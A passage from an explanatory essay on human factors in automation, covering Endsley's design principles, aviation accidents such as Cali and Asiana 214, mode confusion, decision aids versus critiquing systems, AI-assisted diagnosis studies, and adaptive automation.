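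In her 2000 slides, Endsley described people in the queuing conditions as the "most out-of-the-loop", even though the table lists Full Automation as the condition where the person does nothing. Being out of the loop evidently depends on where people direct their attention as well as on how many functions the machine has taken over. Planning the next ten moves may keep a person from watching the boxes, which someone with nothing to do is still free to do. The National Academies raise the same concern about systems in which the operator sets only a goal and the machine works through the steps, because these systems queue up more work at a time.

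### Awareness went the other way

The target experiment gave nearly the opposite result on awareness from the route experiment. Again only level 2 awareness differed, measured here by how well students understood which boxes had priority and how far along they were. But students understood this better when the computer made or shared the selection (automation levels 6, 8, 9 and 10) than under Manual Control or any other level. This included students under Full Automation, who had no part in the task.

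Kaber and Endsley explained this by workload. Students who had to monitor, plan and choose had less time to look at the boxes, and automating the choice gave some of that time back. Endsley and Kaber found that workload was lower when the computer selected. This fits Endsley's view that people perform well when they are involved but not overloaded. Automating some of the work helped with the boxes because they overwhelmed people, but automating the thinking in the route problems reduced understanding because people already had time to think.

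I would be more confident in that explanation if someone had used it to predict the results. Lower awareness under automation now counts as evidence of passivity and higher awareness as evidence of relief from overload, so either result fits the theory. An experimenter could test it by first predicting that automating the choice will reduce awareness when the target task is easy and increase it when the task is hard, then running the task with few boxes and with many.

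Higher awareness also did not correspond to faster recovery. Students under Automated Decision Making understood the boxes relatively well but were among the slowest to recover. Students took the awareness test and faced the failures in separate trials, so the experiment cannot show what each student knew when the automation stopped. Still, if poor understanding were the main cause of slow recovery, students at that level should have recovered faster.

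The evidence for keeping people involved in decisions is therefore uneven. The route experiment supports it directly. The target experiment supports keeping people involved in carrying out the work step by step, but a computer could take over the choice with no loss of performance and some gain in understanding. Kaber's doctoral thesis, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, combined five of the levels with changes of control over time, and Batch Processing was again best overall. The National Academies later judged that intermediate levels improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

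### From students to pilots

If each of the thirty students did two trials with failures, the ten levels of automation averaged only six such trials each. With so few, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between two levels, so the finding that it hardly matters who selects is less secure than the finding that help with implementing has a large benefit.

The failures also differed from the ones that had worried Norman and Bainbridge. They came every few minutes, so students had good reason to expect another, and each one returned the whole task to the student. The target task did not test whether people would notice a hidden error like the one on the Royal Majesty. The frequent failures probably made the highly automated levels look safer than they would be after months of faultless operation.

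Students may also use automation differently from experts. In their 1993 experiment, Endsley and Kiris tested 45 Air Force pilots and 45 students, and found that the two groups differed in how they used information about the expert system's confidence. But both groups decided fastest when the display rated each option high, medium or low instead of giving a percentage, a bar or a rank.

By the summer of 2000, Kaber had a simulator of the MD-11 cockpit and planned to test five of the ten levels with private pilots from around Starkville, Mississippi. They would fly a re-creation of the approach to Cali and answer SAGAT questions from a bank of about 45. Airline pilots would fly later in Atlanta, using different scenarios because they would already know what had gone wrong at Cali.

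## Endsley's principles on what to automate and who decides, 2003 to 2012

Endsley turned this research into advice for designers in *Designing for situation awareness* (2003), a handbook she wrote with Betty Bolté and Debra Jones. She and Jones expanded their discussion of the principles in the second edition (2012). Some principles apply to any display. *Cognitive States Matter*, a later paper on smart vehicles, reprints several of these: designers should organize information around the operator's goals, present its meaning directly, help the operator project what comes next, and give an overview across all goals.

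Other principles are specific to automation. Seven of them concern how to divide the work:

- Automate only if necessary.
- Automate routine actions before tasks that require thinking.
- Support the operator's awareness instead of supplying decisions.
- Keep the operator in control and in the loop.
- Avoid long queues of tasks for the machine to carry out.
- Avoid cues that steer the operator's attention to selected items.
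- Choose decision aids that work with the operator's own reasoning, for example by criticizing a plan.

The rest, on modes, visible status and consistency, concern how the automation behaves once designers have divided the work.

### Choosing what to automate

The reason for automating only where necessary is that automation has drawbacks even when it works. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air defence, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) pointed out that operators of automated systems often have less to do from moment to moment but more indications to monitor, because the system has more parts. Crew members also interact less, so they may be out of practice at working together when they need to. The FAA's design standard allows designers to automate a function only if doing so improves the system's performance without reducing the user's involvement or awareness.

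In the experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), people made larger tracking errors by hand than with either partial or full automation. But they responded faster in the monitoring part of the work under partial automation than under full automation. A designer who cares only about accurate tracking should automate, while one who needs the operator to notice things has a reason to automate only partly. The paper describes automating whenever feasible as poor design.

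The clearest exception is a task that people cannot do in the time available. Hawley and colleagues thought air defence had become one, because incoming missiles approach too fast for crews to work without automatic data processing. Outside such cases, it is often unclear what counts as "necessary". An airline, for example, might consider an autopilot necessary because it saves fuel. The principle is probably most useful for putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to automate a function, by requiring them to say what the operator will lose.

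Under the second principle, designers who have decided to automate something should start with routine actions. Help with these actions benefited students most in the target experiment.

Routine work can still give operators information, though. In the 1987 fuel leak, a pilot flying by hand would have felt the aircraft pulling increasingly to one side. Because the autopilot had taken over this routine task, the crew lost their best warning. Designers who automate such a task need to find out what the operator was learning from it and provide that information some other way.

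The principle also allows computers to do some mental work. The National Academies judged that AI would be most useful, and least likely to put people out of the loop, when it combines large amounts of data from different sources to help them understand events. This kind of help leaves the choice to the operator.

### What the display at Cali left out

Endsley's analysis of the 1995 Cali crash illustrates the difference between helping operators carry out a plan and helping them understand their situation. The trouble began before the crew typed "R", when they took a clearance to the Cali radio beacon as permission to fly straight there and entered "direct CLO" (CLO is the beacon's code). The flight management system then dropped an intermediate beacon, Tulua, from their displayed route, although the controller had asked them to report passing it.

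After the runway change, the crew had to find new charts and reprogram the route in many steps while descending. The charts and the computer used different names for some of the same points. Endsley's example is a point called CF19 in one source and FF19 in the other. The area had no radar coverage, so the controller could not see the aircraft turn the wrong way.

Endsley calls one of the resulting dangers a false world. The magenta line on the screen joined whatever points the crew had entered, so a route into a mountain looked as tidy as a safe one. To check the route, the pilots had to compare the vivid screen with a paper map, which Endsley thought people under time pressure were likely to ignore.

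The display supported local awareness, but that could not replace what Endsley calls global awareness, an understanding across all the crew's goals, including staying above the terrain and getting down to the new runway. The aircraft hit the mountain at about 8,900 feet, and four of the 163 people on board survived.

Endsley recommended a single display that would combine the lateral path, the vertical path and a check against reality. It might have shown the descent path running into a ridge several minutes ahead. Any pilot who saw that would have stopped descending, so the display would not have needed to recommend a new route. She also wanted designers to eliminate or greatly simplify reprogramming in critical phases of flight, and wanted pilots to learn when to switch to a lower level of automation. In her view, the crew at Cali showed a kind of fixation in which people keep trying to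 make the automation work.

Colombia's aviation authority put more of the blame on the crew. The probable causes it listed included their poor planning of the approach, inadequate use of the automation, failure to abandon the approach despite numerous cues, and lack of awareness of the terrain. The two accounts are compatible. Even with the same display, a crew could have survived by climbing as soon as they were confused.

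The Cali accident also shows a limit of the principle. When the ground proximity alarm sounded its command to pull up, the pilots had only seconds left, and a command was far more useful than a map. They obeyed it but left the speed brakes extended, which reduced the climb. A system that helps people understand the situation early and gives commands when only seconds remain would suit both stages of the accident.

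### When the advice is wrong

Endsley's preference for supporting awareness is based on a problem with decision aids. Good advice improves decisions, but people who receive bad advice may do worse than they would with none. They can protect themselves only by working out the answer on their own, which removes much of the reason for having the aid.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this with 30 airline pilots who had to change routes during simulated flights. The researchers expected planning programs to be brittle, or likely to fail in situations their designers did not anticipate, because their models of the world are incomplete. In one version of the program, pilots sketched a route on a map and the computer worked out details such as fuel use. In another, they could also ask for a route that met limits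 they set, such as on turbulence. In the third, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

When the computer proposed a poor route, pilots who saw the proposal were more likely to choose that route than pilots who had to sketch their own. All of them could see the weather and were free to reject the proposal. This probably happened because an early suggestion changes how people look at everything after it. Pilots given a complete route tend to ask whether it is acceptable, rather than where the dangers are, as they would have to if they started with only a map.

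Some arithmetic shows why the order matters. Suppose a pilot alone chooses a good route 90 percent of the time and the computer does so 85 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, at least one of them will be right 98.5 percent of the time, and a pilot who could always recognize the better route would match that figure. But a pilot who always follows the computer will be right only 85 percent of the time, which is worse than working alone. Designers often add an aid hoping for the higher figure, but display its recommendation in a way that makes pilots more likely to simply follow it.

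In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared status displays, which showed pilots where ice had formed on the aircraft, with command displays, which showed them how to respond. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses. A pilot with an iced wing should lower the nose and add power, but these actions can make things worse if the ice is on the tail.

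Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had the status display, nine had the command display and nine had neither. Both displays helped when accurate. When the displays were inaccurate, pilots who had them handled the ice worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

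This is fairly strong support for Endsley's principle, because the two displays used the same information about the ice and differed mainly in whether they also prescribed an action. The groups were small, though, and the status display also misled people. "Ice on the tail" is already an interpretation, and a trained pilot who believes it knows what to do next. Supporting awareness reduces but doesn't eliminate the harm from a wrong answer, probably because it gives the pilot one more step at which to notice that something doesn't fit.

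### Cues that hide what they leave out

A computer can also steer a decision by highlighting some of the information. If a display draws a box around three of twenty aircraft, the operator will look at those three first and may never properly check the others. Endsley therefore advises against such cues, even though they seem to offer information without a recommendation.

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999), in *Target Cueing in Visual Search*, had people search a simulated landscape for military targets. The display marked some of the targets, and these cues helped people find the ones they expected. But the cues also made people more likely to miss an unexpected, unmarked target, even though it was more important than the others. The cues were accurate, but they drew people's attention to the marked locations and away from the unmarked target.

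The evidence from medicine is more favourable to cues. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, about 106,000 women had their scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. The AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. With AI support, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 percent fewer readings. The trial did not separate the effect of the marks from that of sending risky scans to two readers, but its results make a general rule against cueing hard to defend.

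The two results may differ because the operators were looking for different things. A screening radiologist looks for one disease, which the AI has learned to mark. The people in the search experiment also had to notice something other than the marked targets. Endsley's advice seems right for that second kind of work, which includes most flying and military command.

Her objection applies to cues that favour some items over others, not to presenting the same message more noticeably. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, people answered about 5 to 6 percent more accurately when cues came through two channels than when they came through sound alone. The experiment's eye measurements are harder to interpret, because the researchers associated narrower eyelid openings with better awareness when comparing cues but with laxness when comparing automation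 levels.

### Control, information and queues

The principle of keeping the operator "in control and in the loop" combines two requirements. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes an information loop, which keeps a person aware of a system, from a control loop, which lets the person direct it. According to the paper, Endsley and Kiris were mainly discussing the information loop when they described poor performance out of the loop. An operator can be in one loop without the other. For example, a passenger watching the flight map knows where the aircraft is but cannot steer it. An official who must approve a hundred machine decisions an hour can veto them but has no time to understand any of them.

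The Patriot air defence system shows that a formal veto may be of little use. According to Hawley and colleagues, Patriot crews in both Gulf wars successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode that they monitored. But the system also misclassified some of the objects it tracked, and there were an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, particularly in the war that began in 2003. Military boards investigating these attacks blamed them partly on training that emphasized "rote drills rather than high-level judgment". The crews were responsible for catching errors, but their training had not prepared them to judge whether the system was wrong.

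Hawley and colleagues suggested that skill can partly replace continuous involvement. Drawing on research into expertise in similar work, they argued that experts can keep track of a situation with less direct effort than novices and recover their understanding faster after an interruption. A designer might therefore leave an expert further out of the loop than a trainee. However, people become experts through practice, which automation takes away.

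Under the FAA's standard, automation should not be able to veto a user's action without a means of override, "unless there is not enough time for the user to make a decision". The F-16's ground collision system, which takes over only briefly, fits this exception well. If one second of an hour might be too fast for a person, the exception doesn't cover a system that takes over for the whole hour.

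Endsley's advice against long queues comes from the target experiment, where students who queued tasks in advance were the slowest to recover. A queue removes the operator from both loops while it runs. The operator made the queued decisions, but based them on the conditions expected when setting up the queue. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018), the slides for a talk in Norway, still lists advance queuing as one of the features that affect how engaged an operator stays.

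Some work needs queues, such as flight plans. An airliner would probably be less safe if its crew had to enter each leg as they reached it. Researchers have also developed a method called Playbook, in which the operator calls up a prepared sequence of actions, much as a sports team does. According to the National Academies, this reduces workload even in unpredictable conditions, and users find the plays easy to understand. But the committee's concern about queued work applies to Playbook too. A reasonable compromise would be for the machine to stop at points where the operator might have changed their mind because of new conditions. For example, a queued descent could pause at a safe altitude until the pilot confirmed the next step.

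### Aids that question the operator

Endsley still supported the use of decision aids. The last of the seven principles is to create a symbiosis between person and computer, in which the aid tests the operator's thinking. The aid might look for errors in a plan, calculate what would happen if the operator carried it out, or point to evidence that doesn't fit the operator's explanation.

A critiquing system has an advantage over a recommendation because the person thinks first. The person's errors and the system's are then closer to independent, as the arithmetic about routes requires. At Cali, a critiquing system could have responded to the entry "R" with a warning that the new route turned sharply away from the destination. The crew would still have had to decide what to do, but would not have needed more than a minute to notice the turn. The FAA's standard similarly calls for a way to check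 the automation's set-up, because automation failures are often due to set-up errors.

In *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1999) tested a critic, a program that interrupts users when a step looks like a mistake. Laboratory technologists worked on a screen to identify antibodies in patients' blood, which involves ruling out many candidates in turn. Those with the critic made far fewer wrong identifications than those who used the same screen without it.

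A critiquing system responds to a person's work, so it offers little to someone who has no idea how to begin. Critiquing also takes time, so it doesn't suit a pilot who has ten seconds left to decide. If many of the system's objections are mistaken, people will learn to dismiss it, like Norman's back-seat driver. Critiquing suits antibody identification unusually well because the computer can check each step against known rules.

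### When the computer is the better judge

All these arguments assume that the operator's judgement is worth protecting. Hawley and colleagues noted that if designers can specify a task completely, a computer will do it faster and more reliably than a person, so the person adds little. People add more as the task becomes less predictable. Well-informed operators can still make wrong decisions, so a sufficiently accurate recommendation should produce better decisions than a display that leaves the choice to the person.

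How accurate an aid must be for its recommendations to work better than a display of the evidence depends on how people respond to its mistakes. In an invented example, a person choosing between two treatments with a recommendation is right 97 percent of the time when the aid is right and 40 percent of the time when it is wrong. With a display of the evidence, the figures are 93 and 70 percent. If the aid is right in 80 percent of cases, the person makes the correct choice about 88 percent of the time with the evidence display and 86 percent with the recommendation. If the aid is right in 95 percent of cases, the recommendation is better, at about 94 percent compared with 92. The two are equal when the aid is right in about 88 percent of cases.

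The experiments behind Endsley's principle used aids that were often wrong, at least in the cases that mattered, and modern AI is much more accurate at many tasks. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent, and those with only conventional resources scored 74 percent. Access to GPT-4 made little difference even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

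That result is not unusual. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve on the person's results when the person was the better judge, but to fall short of the AI's results when the AI was better. If the only aim is to get the most decisions right, these findings support letting an accurate AI decide, at least where someone has already gathered the relevant facts, as the researchers had done for the doctors.

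But wrong advice still lowers performance. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others, even though all of them had been trained to use AI.

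The comparison that bears most directly on Endsley's principle is in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024). Participants judged house prices with help from an AI. Some saw its recommendation, while others saw the evidence for and against each possible answer, with no recommendation. Those who saw the evidence made more accurate decisions and followed the AI less often when it was wrong. They were also slightly more likely to reject it when it was right, as one would expect.

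Endsley's principle still holds for modern AI when the aid makes a fair number of mistakes and the person has some chance of recognizing them. It is much weaker when the aid is nearly always right, or when the person checking its answers can't tell the wrong ones from the right ones. None of these recent experiments tested the other reason for keeping people informed, that they may have to take over. A doctor who accepts excellent recommendations every day for five years may make better decisions throughout that time but be less able to manage when the system is down.

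## Endsley's principles on modes, visible status and consistency, 2003 to 2012

Three principles in the handbook by Endsley and Jones cover how automation should behave and what the operator should see of it, once designers have decided what to automate. Designers should avoid creating many modes, make modes and system states salient (hard to overlook), and keep the automation consistent from one mode to another.

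O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, distinguish modes from levels of automation. Their example of modes is a navigation device that can plan routes for driving or for walking. In a city full of one-way streets, the two modes can give completely different routes to the same destination. Both modes automate the same amount of planning, but a driver who has left the device in walking mode may turn the wrong way into a one-way street.

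### How modes multiply

A machine with one on/off setting has two possible states. Each additional independent on/off setting doubles that number, so *n* settings give 2 to the power *n* states. Five settings give 32 and ten give 1,024.

Consistency matters more as designers add modes. The operator of a machine with five settings has to learn only five rules if each setting always has the same effect, but may have to learn 32 different behaviours if the effect of each depends on the other four.

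*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) quotes a 2004 Boeing paper as saying that a typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, lateral path and vertical path. If 5 of these were for thrust, 8 for the lateral path and 12 for the vertical path, with one active in each group, there would be 480 combinations. The system would block many of them, but pilots would then need to know which ones, and what happens if they try to select them.

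Settings in different groups also affect each other. In 1979 the captain of a DC-10 over Luxembourg turned a knob to set a speed and may also have pulled it. Pulling it would have changed the mode of the autothrottle, which controls engine power. That would have switched the autopilot from holding the airspeed to vertical speed mode. The autopilot then kept raising the nose to maintain its rate of climb until the aircraft stalled.

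Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, describes how Vakil and Hansman tried to measure this complexity. They counted the independent paths through the automation logic of four Boeing airliners and found extremely high counts for mode transitions. They also surveyed 93 pilots online, who found the same transitions problematic. Pilots with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but that would not explain why they complained about the transitions with high path counts.

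### Modes that pilots select and modes that change by themselves

The crew of the Airbus at Strasbourg seem to have entered a descent rate when they wanted a descent angle. They used the same knob and window for both. The window showed a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33" and one of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3". The aircraft hit a mountain, and 87 of the 96 people on board died.

According to the accident report quoted by Rosenkrans, the crew "believed the vertical mode selected on the autopilot to be other than" the actual one. Both pilots died, so investigators had to infer what they believed.

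The cockpit displayed the mode, but the two entries looked too similar. Airbus later changed the window to show all four digits of a descent rate, which made the modes easier to tell apart without removing either or adding an alarm.

Modes can also change without the pilot selecting anything. Often this is by design, as when an autopilot reaches the chosen altitude and switches from climbing to level flight. But in February 2007, the first officer of a DC-9 was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to climb. The crew noticed only when an alert sounded 250 feet above their assigned altitude. That December, turbulence from another aircraft knocked a Boeing 737 out of the mode that was turning it to a selected heading. Neither pilot noticed until an air traffic controller corrected them, and the aircraft ended up about 70 degrees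 off course.

Automatic mode changes are probably more dangerous, because an operator who selects a mode at least knows that something has changed. Research by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, gives some support to this. It found that people relied on the automation more appropriately when handoffs of a task between person and machine were voluntary than when they were forced. However, awareness was best when handoffs were voluntary and the display did not show the automation's state. This fits poorly with the principle of visible status, although people who have just made a change themselves may not need to see it displayed.

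### Finding a hidden state in a cruise control

A designer can find some mode errors before anyone makes them by diagramming the machine's states and the events that move it between them. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) demonstrated the method on a car's cruise control after Degani nearly had an accident with one.

Degani was driving on a highway in the rain and set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. He took an exit that led downhill and then up to a curve at a busy intersection, and lifted his foot to let the car slow down. When its speed fell just below 40, the cruise control made the car accelerate. He lost control as it sped into the intersection, which was empty.

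The cruise control has five states:

| State | Who controls the speed | What leads to this state |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | Switching the system off |
| On | Driver | Switching the system on |
| Speed stored | Driver | Braking while the system is engaged |
| Overridden | Driver | Pressing the gas pedal while the system is holding the speed |
| Active | Machine | Pressing "set speed" or "resume", or slowing to the set speed while the system is overridden |

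The designer next looks for states that the driver cannot tell apart. "On" and "Overridden" look identical because the switches are in the same position and the car has no cruise control indicator. The designer then checks whether the same event has different results in the two states. If the driver releases the gas pedal, the car keeps slowing down in the "On" state, but the system takes over at 40 in the "Overridden" state. "Overridden" is therefore a hidden state, and it leads to the only transition in the diagram that the driver does not start directly.

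Andre and Degani assumed that the driver remembers no earlier actions, since they thought the display should make memory unnecessary. Even a driver who understands the system perfectly then cannot predict what the car will do. Training would not solve this problem, but a light showing "cruise 40" would. The designer could instead make the system clear its set speed after a minute of driving above it, which would remove the hidden state but annoy drivers on long overtaking manoeuvres.

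The diagram shows that an error is possible, not how often people will make it. For larger systems, researchers need software to search the combinations. According to Rosenkrans, a team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins ran such a search on a simplified model of a regional jet's autopilot and flight guidance logic. Even with a partial analysis, they found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, and surprising ways of entering and leaving unusual modes.

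### San Francisco and the need for consistency

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high as it approached San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying selected flight level change mode, and the aircraft began to climb towards the altitude the crew had set in case they had to abandon the landing. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then changed to HOLD mode, in which it stays engaged but does not control the speed.

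According to the NTSB's 2014 report, the pilot expected the autothrottle to add power if the aircraft became too slow. It would have done so in most other modes. The speed fell to about 103 knots, when it should have been 137, and the aircraft hit the sea wall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The NTSB's probable cause included the unintended loss of automatic speed control, but also the crew's mismanagement of the descent and poor monitoring of the airspeed, which was on the display in front of them.

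The labels also included the word HOLD. But to tell from the labels whether the automation was controlling the speed, a pilot had to know that HOLD was an exception. The pilot also had to check the vertical mode, because the autopilot can control speed by raising or lowering the nose, and then check that the autopilot was on.

This accident shows why Endsley's principle of consistency applies to how automation behaves as well as how it is labelled. When a protection works in most modes, operators learn to expect it in all of them. HOLD was useful because it let pilots set the thrust levers by hand without the autothrottle moving them back. A designer could keep that function and still have the autothrottle step in at a dangerously low speed.

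Other aircraft have similar exceptions. Boeing told a safety seminar in 2007 that the lateral navigation mode limits how steeply an aircraft banks in cruise when thrust is limited, while the heading select mode does not. Boeing researchers also found that some pilots wrongly assumed every vertical navigation mode took its target altitude from the flight plan. In February 2007, a Boeing 757 crew descended in flight level change mode, which does not follow the altitude restrictions on an approach. The captain noticed at about 9,400 feet, just before a point they had to cross at 10,000 feet or higher.

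Inconsistency led to a crash at Nagoya in 1994. The crew of an Airbus A300 had accidentally selected go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb, and thought they had fully disengaged it. They pushed the nose down to continue their approach, as they would in normal flight. The automation countered their inputs until the aircraft stalled and crashed.

Norman's 1983 design lessons, reprinted in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, already included the general rule "Lack of consistency leads to errors".

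### Why pilots miss mode changes on the display

Pilots read the current modes from the flight mode annunciator, a strip of short labels at the top of the main flight display. When a mode changes, a green box briefly appears around the new label. According to the Boeing paper, pilots still miss 30 to 40 percent of these changes.

A pilot who has just pressed a button may know the new mode without looking at the label, so the 30 to 40 percent figure does not measure how often pilots are wrong about the mode. Most missed changes are probably harmless. A 1995 simulator experiment is more worrying. The researchers made the vertical mode change without any command from the pilots, and although the display announced each change in the normal way, 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

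Endsley's account of attention helps explain this. People look for information that serves their current goal, and they also notice things that stand out. Pilots have a reason to check the mode label when they expect a change. Otherwise, they depend on the display to catch their eye. In an eye-tracking study of airline crews, *Mode monitoring and call-outs* (2006), Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker found that pilots paid very little attention to the annunciator when they weren't expecting a change.

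Something that appears suddenly attracts attention, but only while it is new. In its guidance on flight guidance systems, the FAA suggests boxing and flashing a label for about 10 seconds when a mode that was waiting to engage becomes active. A pilot who spends those 10 seconds studying a chart will look up to a steady label that is no more noticeable than the old one. A display therefore needs both a temporary signal for the change and a lasting indication of the mode. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends both. It also recommends that displays show the automation's goals in the current mode and the conditions that would make it switch to another, which a label such as "HOLD" does not do.

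Location matters because people can read small text only by looking straight at it, and the annunciator is usually at the edge of the pilot's view. In *Peripheral visual feedback* (2001), Nikolic and Sarter tested displays that pilots could notice without looking directly at them. Compared with the usual display, these displays helped pilots detect more uncommanded mode changes, and detect them faster, without doing worse on their other visual tasks.

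Another solution is to put the mode information where pilots already look. In a 2018 simulator experiment, researchers drew a green border around the speed, altitude or other value that the automation was controlling. The 20 participants, 12 of whom were pilots, needed shorter glances and reported less workload with the borders than with labels alone. But they had been told to watch for mode changes, and the researchers did not report how many changes the participants missed. The experiment shows that the borders are easier to read, but it does not show whether they would alert a pilot who was not expecting a mode change.

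Pilots can notice a sound or a vibration wherever they are looking. Sklar and Sarter (1999) found in *Good Vibrations* that pilots detected more uncommanded mode changes, and responded faster, when they felt a vibration than when they had only a visual signal. The vibration did not interfere with their visual tasks.

### Salience as a limited budget

A signal stands out only if most of the things around it do not, so not every mode change should come with a flash, a sound and a vibration. If an approach involved 12 mode changes and each produced a 10-second flash, the display could flash for a total of two minutes, and pilots would soon learn that most of the flashes did not matter. The professional pilots in the green-border experiment strongly opposed announcing mode changes by sound.

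People turn down signals that come too often, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did with their depth alarm. *From Sensing to Sense-Making* describes the same problem in hospitals. O'Hara and colleagues recommend grading the automation's messages by importance so that they do not intrude too much.

Designers could sensibly use quiet signals for mode changes that the pilot selected, and save stronger ones for changes that the pilot did not command or that remove a protection. The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group from government and industry, recommended at least an alert when the desired mode conflicts with the aircraft's energy, meaning its combination of speed and height. At San Francisco, such an alert could have warned the crew that the aircraft was low and slow while the autothrottle was not controlling the speed.

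The principle covers system states as well as modes, because automation can run into trouble without changing mode. Endsley's 2018 slides list boundary conditions, the limits of what the automation can handle, among the things that should be salient. In its guidance, the FAA says a sound may be warranted when an autopilot has to keep correcting for something unusual or is nearing its limits. Some specialists call such a warning "bark before bite", and it would have helped the crew whose autopilot hid a fuel leak in 1987.

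### Are more modes worth having?

Modes are useful because, as O'Hara and colleagues point out, they let a system do different tasks, or do the same task in different ways as conditions change. An autopilot with only one way to descend might suit a quiet arrival but not a controller's request to get down quickly. In an Australian survey reported by Gawron, pilots did not think that automation had gone too far, although they reported difficulty selecting modes and keeping track of them.

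Andre and Degani replied that adding functions can make a product less useful, because people can't benefit from modes they can't tell apart. Whether a given mode makes a product less useful depends on how often people need it and how serious a mistake would be. A rarely used mode is especially hard to justify if the automation can enter it by itself, since pilots will have had little practice recognizing it.

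A system can have fewer modes without having fewer functions. Boeing presented a design for a future flight guidance system in which seven modes covered everything from taxiing to landing. Its labels described what the aircraft was doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", so that pilots would not have to memorize rules for each mode. Pilots would also use the same modes and controls for an approach as for the rest of the flight. The design weakens the argument that airliners need 25 modes, but it was a prototype, and a simple label can still hide a complicated rule. For example, "CLIMB" does not show the altitude at which the aircraft will stop climbing.

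Airlines can reduce the number of modes their pilots use without waiting for new aircraft, and some do this by prohibiting certain modes. This simplifies the pilots' choice, but the automation can still switch modes by itself. In 2006 the United States updated its design rules for flight guidance systems for the first time since 1964, partly because of mode confusion. In 2013 a working group of government and industry specialists reported that mode confusion errors were still occurring. Airliners stay in service for decades, so many crews were still flying with the older designs.

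## Adaptive automation: shifting control during the task

Most of the experiments described so far kept the level of automation fixed throughout a trial. Adaptive automation changes it while the operator is working. An air traffic controller might plan descents alone when traffic is light, receive computed descent paths when it builds up, and go back to planning alone when it thins out. The designer then doesn't have to find one level that suits every condition.

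### Relieving operators and re-engaging them

William Rouse, an American systems engineer, set out the idea of adaptive automation in *Adaptive aiding for human/computer control* (1988). As the title suggests, one aim was to help people when they needed it. In 1986, Morris and Rouse had found that adaptive help with locating targets improved performance in a simulated aerial search.

Researchers use adaptive automation to give underloaded operators more work as well as to relieve overloaded ones. The National Academies describe it as inserting periods of manual work into an automated task so that operators stay engaged and keep their skills. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* combines the two aims by trying to keep the operator within a band of "proper" workload.

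But an operator can have a reasonable amount of work and still be unaware of the situation. A ship's officer who spends a quiet watch on paperwork may be comfortably busy and not know where the ship is.

The psychologist Raja Parasuraman, with Mouloua and Hilburn, pursued both aims in an experiment published in *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999). Twenty-four pilots flew a one-hour simulated flight in which they tracked a target by hand, managed fuel and watched an automated engine display for failures. The tracking was difficult for the first 20 minutes, easy for the next 20 and difficult again for the last 20, to imitate the workload of take-off, cruise and landing.

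For eight of the pilots, an altitude hold handled half of the tracking in the difficult phases, and they ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes in the easy phase. Another eight had the reverse, with help in the easy phase and extra work in the difficult phases. The last eight had no changes in automation.

Pilots with the well-timed changes did better on all three tasks than the other two groups and reported less workload. They also detected more failures of the engine automation, even in the last phase, when the engine task was automatic again. Pilots with the badly timed changes did no better than those with none. Failure detection is a closer measure of awareness than a workload rating. But in the last phase, the pilots with well-timed changes had both recent practice on the engine task and help with tracking, so the experiment cannot show which of these helped them detect more failures.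 The experimenters also knew in advance when the flight would be difficult, whereas a real system needs some signal that the operator is busy.

### Choosing a trigger

The signal that starts a change is called a trigger. The simplest trigger is a fixed schedule, such as ten minutes of manual control every hour. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, does not count scheduled changes as truly adaptive, because a schedule might return work to operators just as they become overloaded.

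Even so, some of the best evidence for returning control comes from an experiment that included a scheduled return. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine task for three 30-minute sessions while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. A second group did so only if they had been detecting too few failures, and a control group left the task automated throughout. All three groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the first two groups detected significantly more than the control group. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66 percent.

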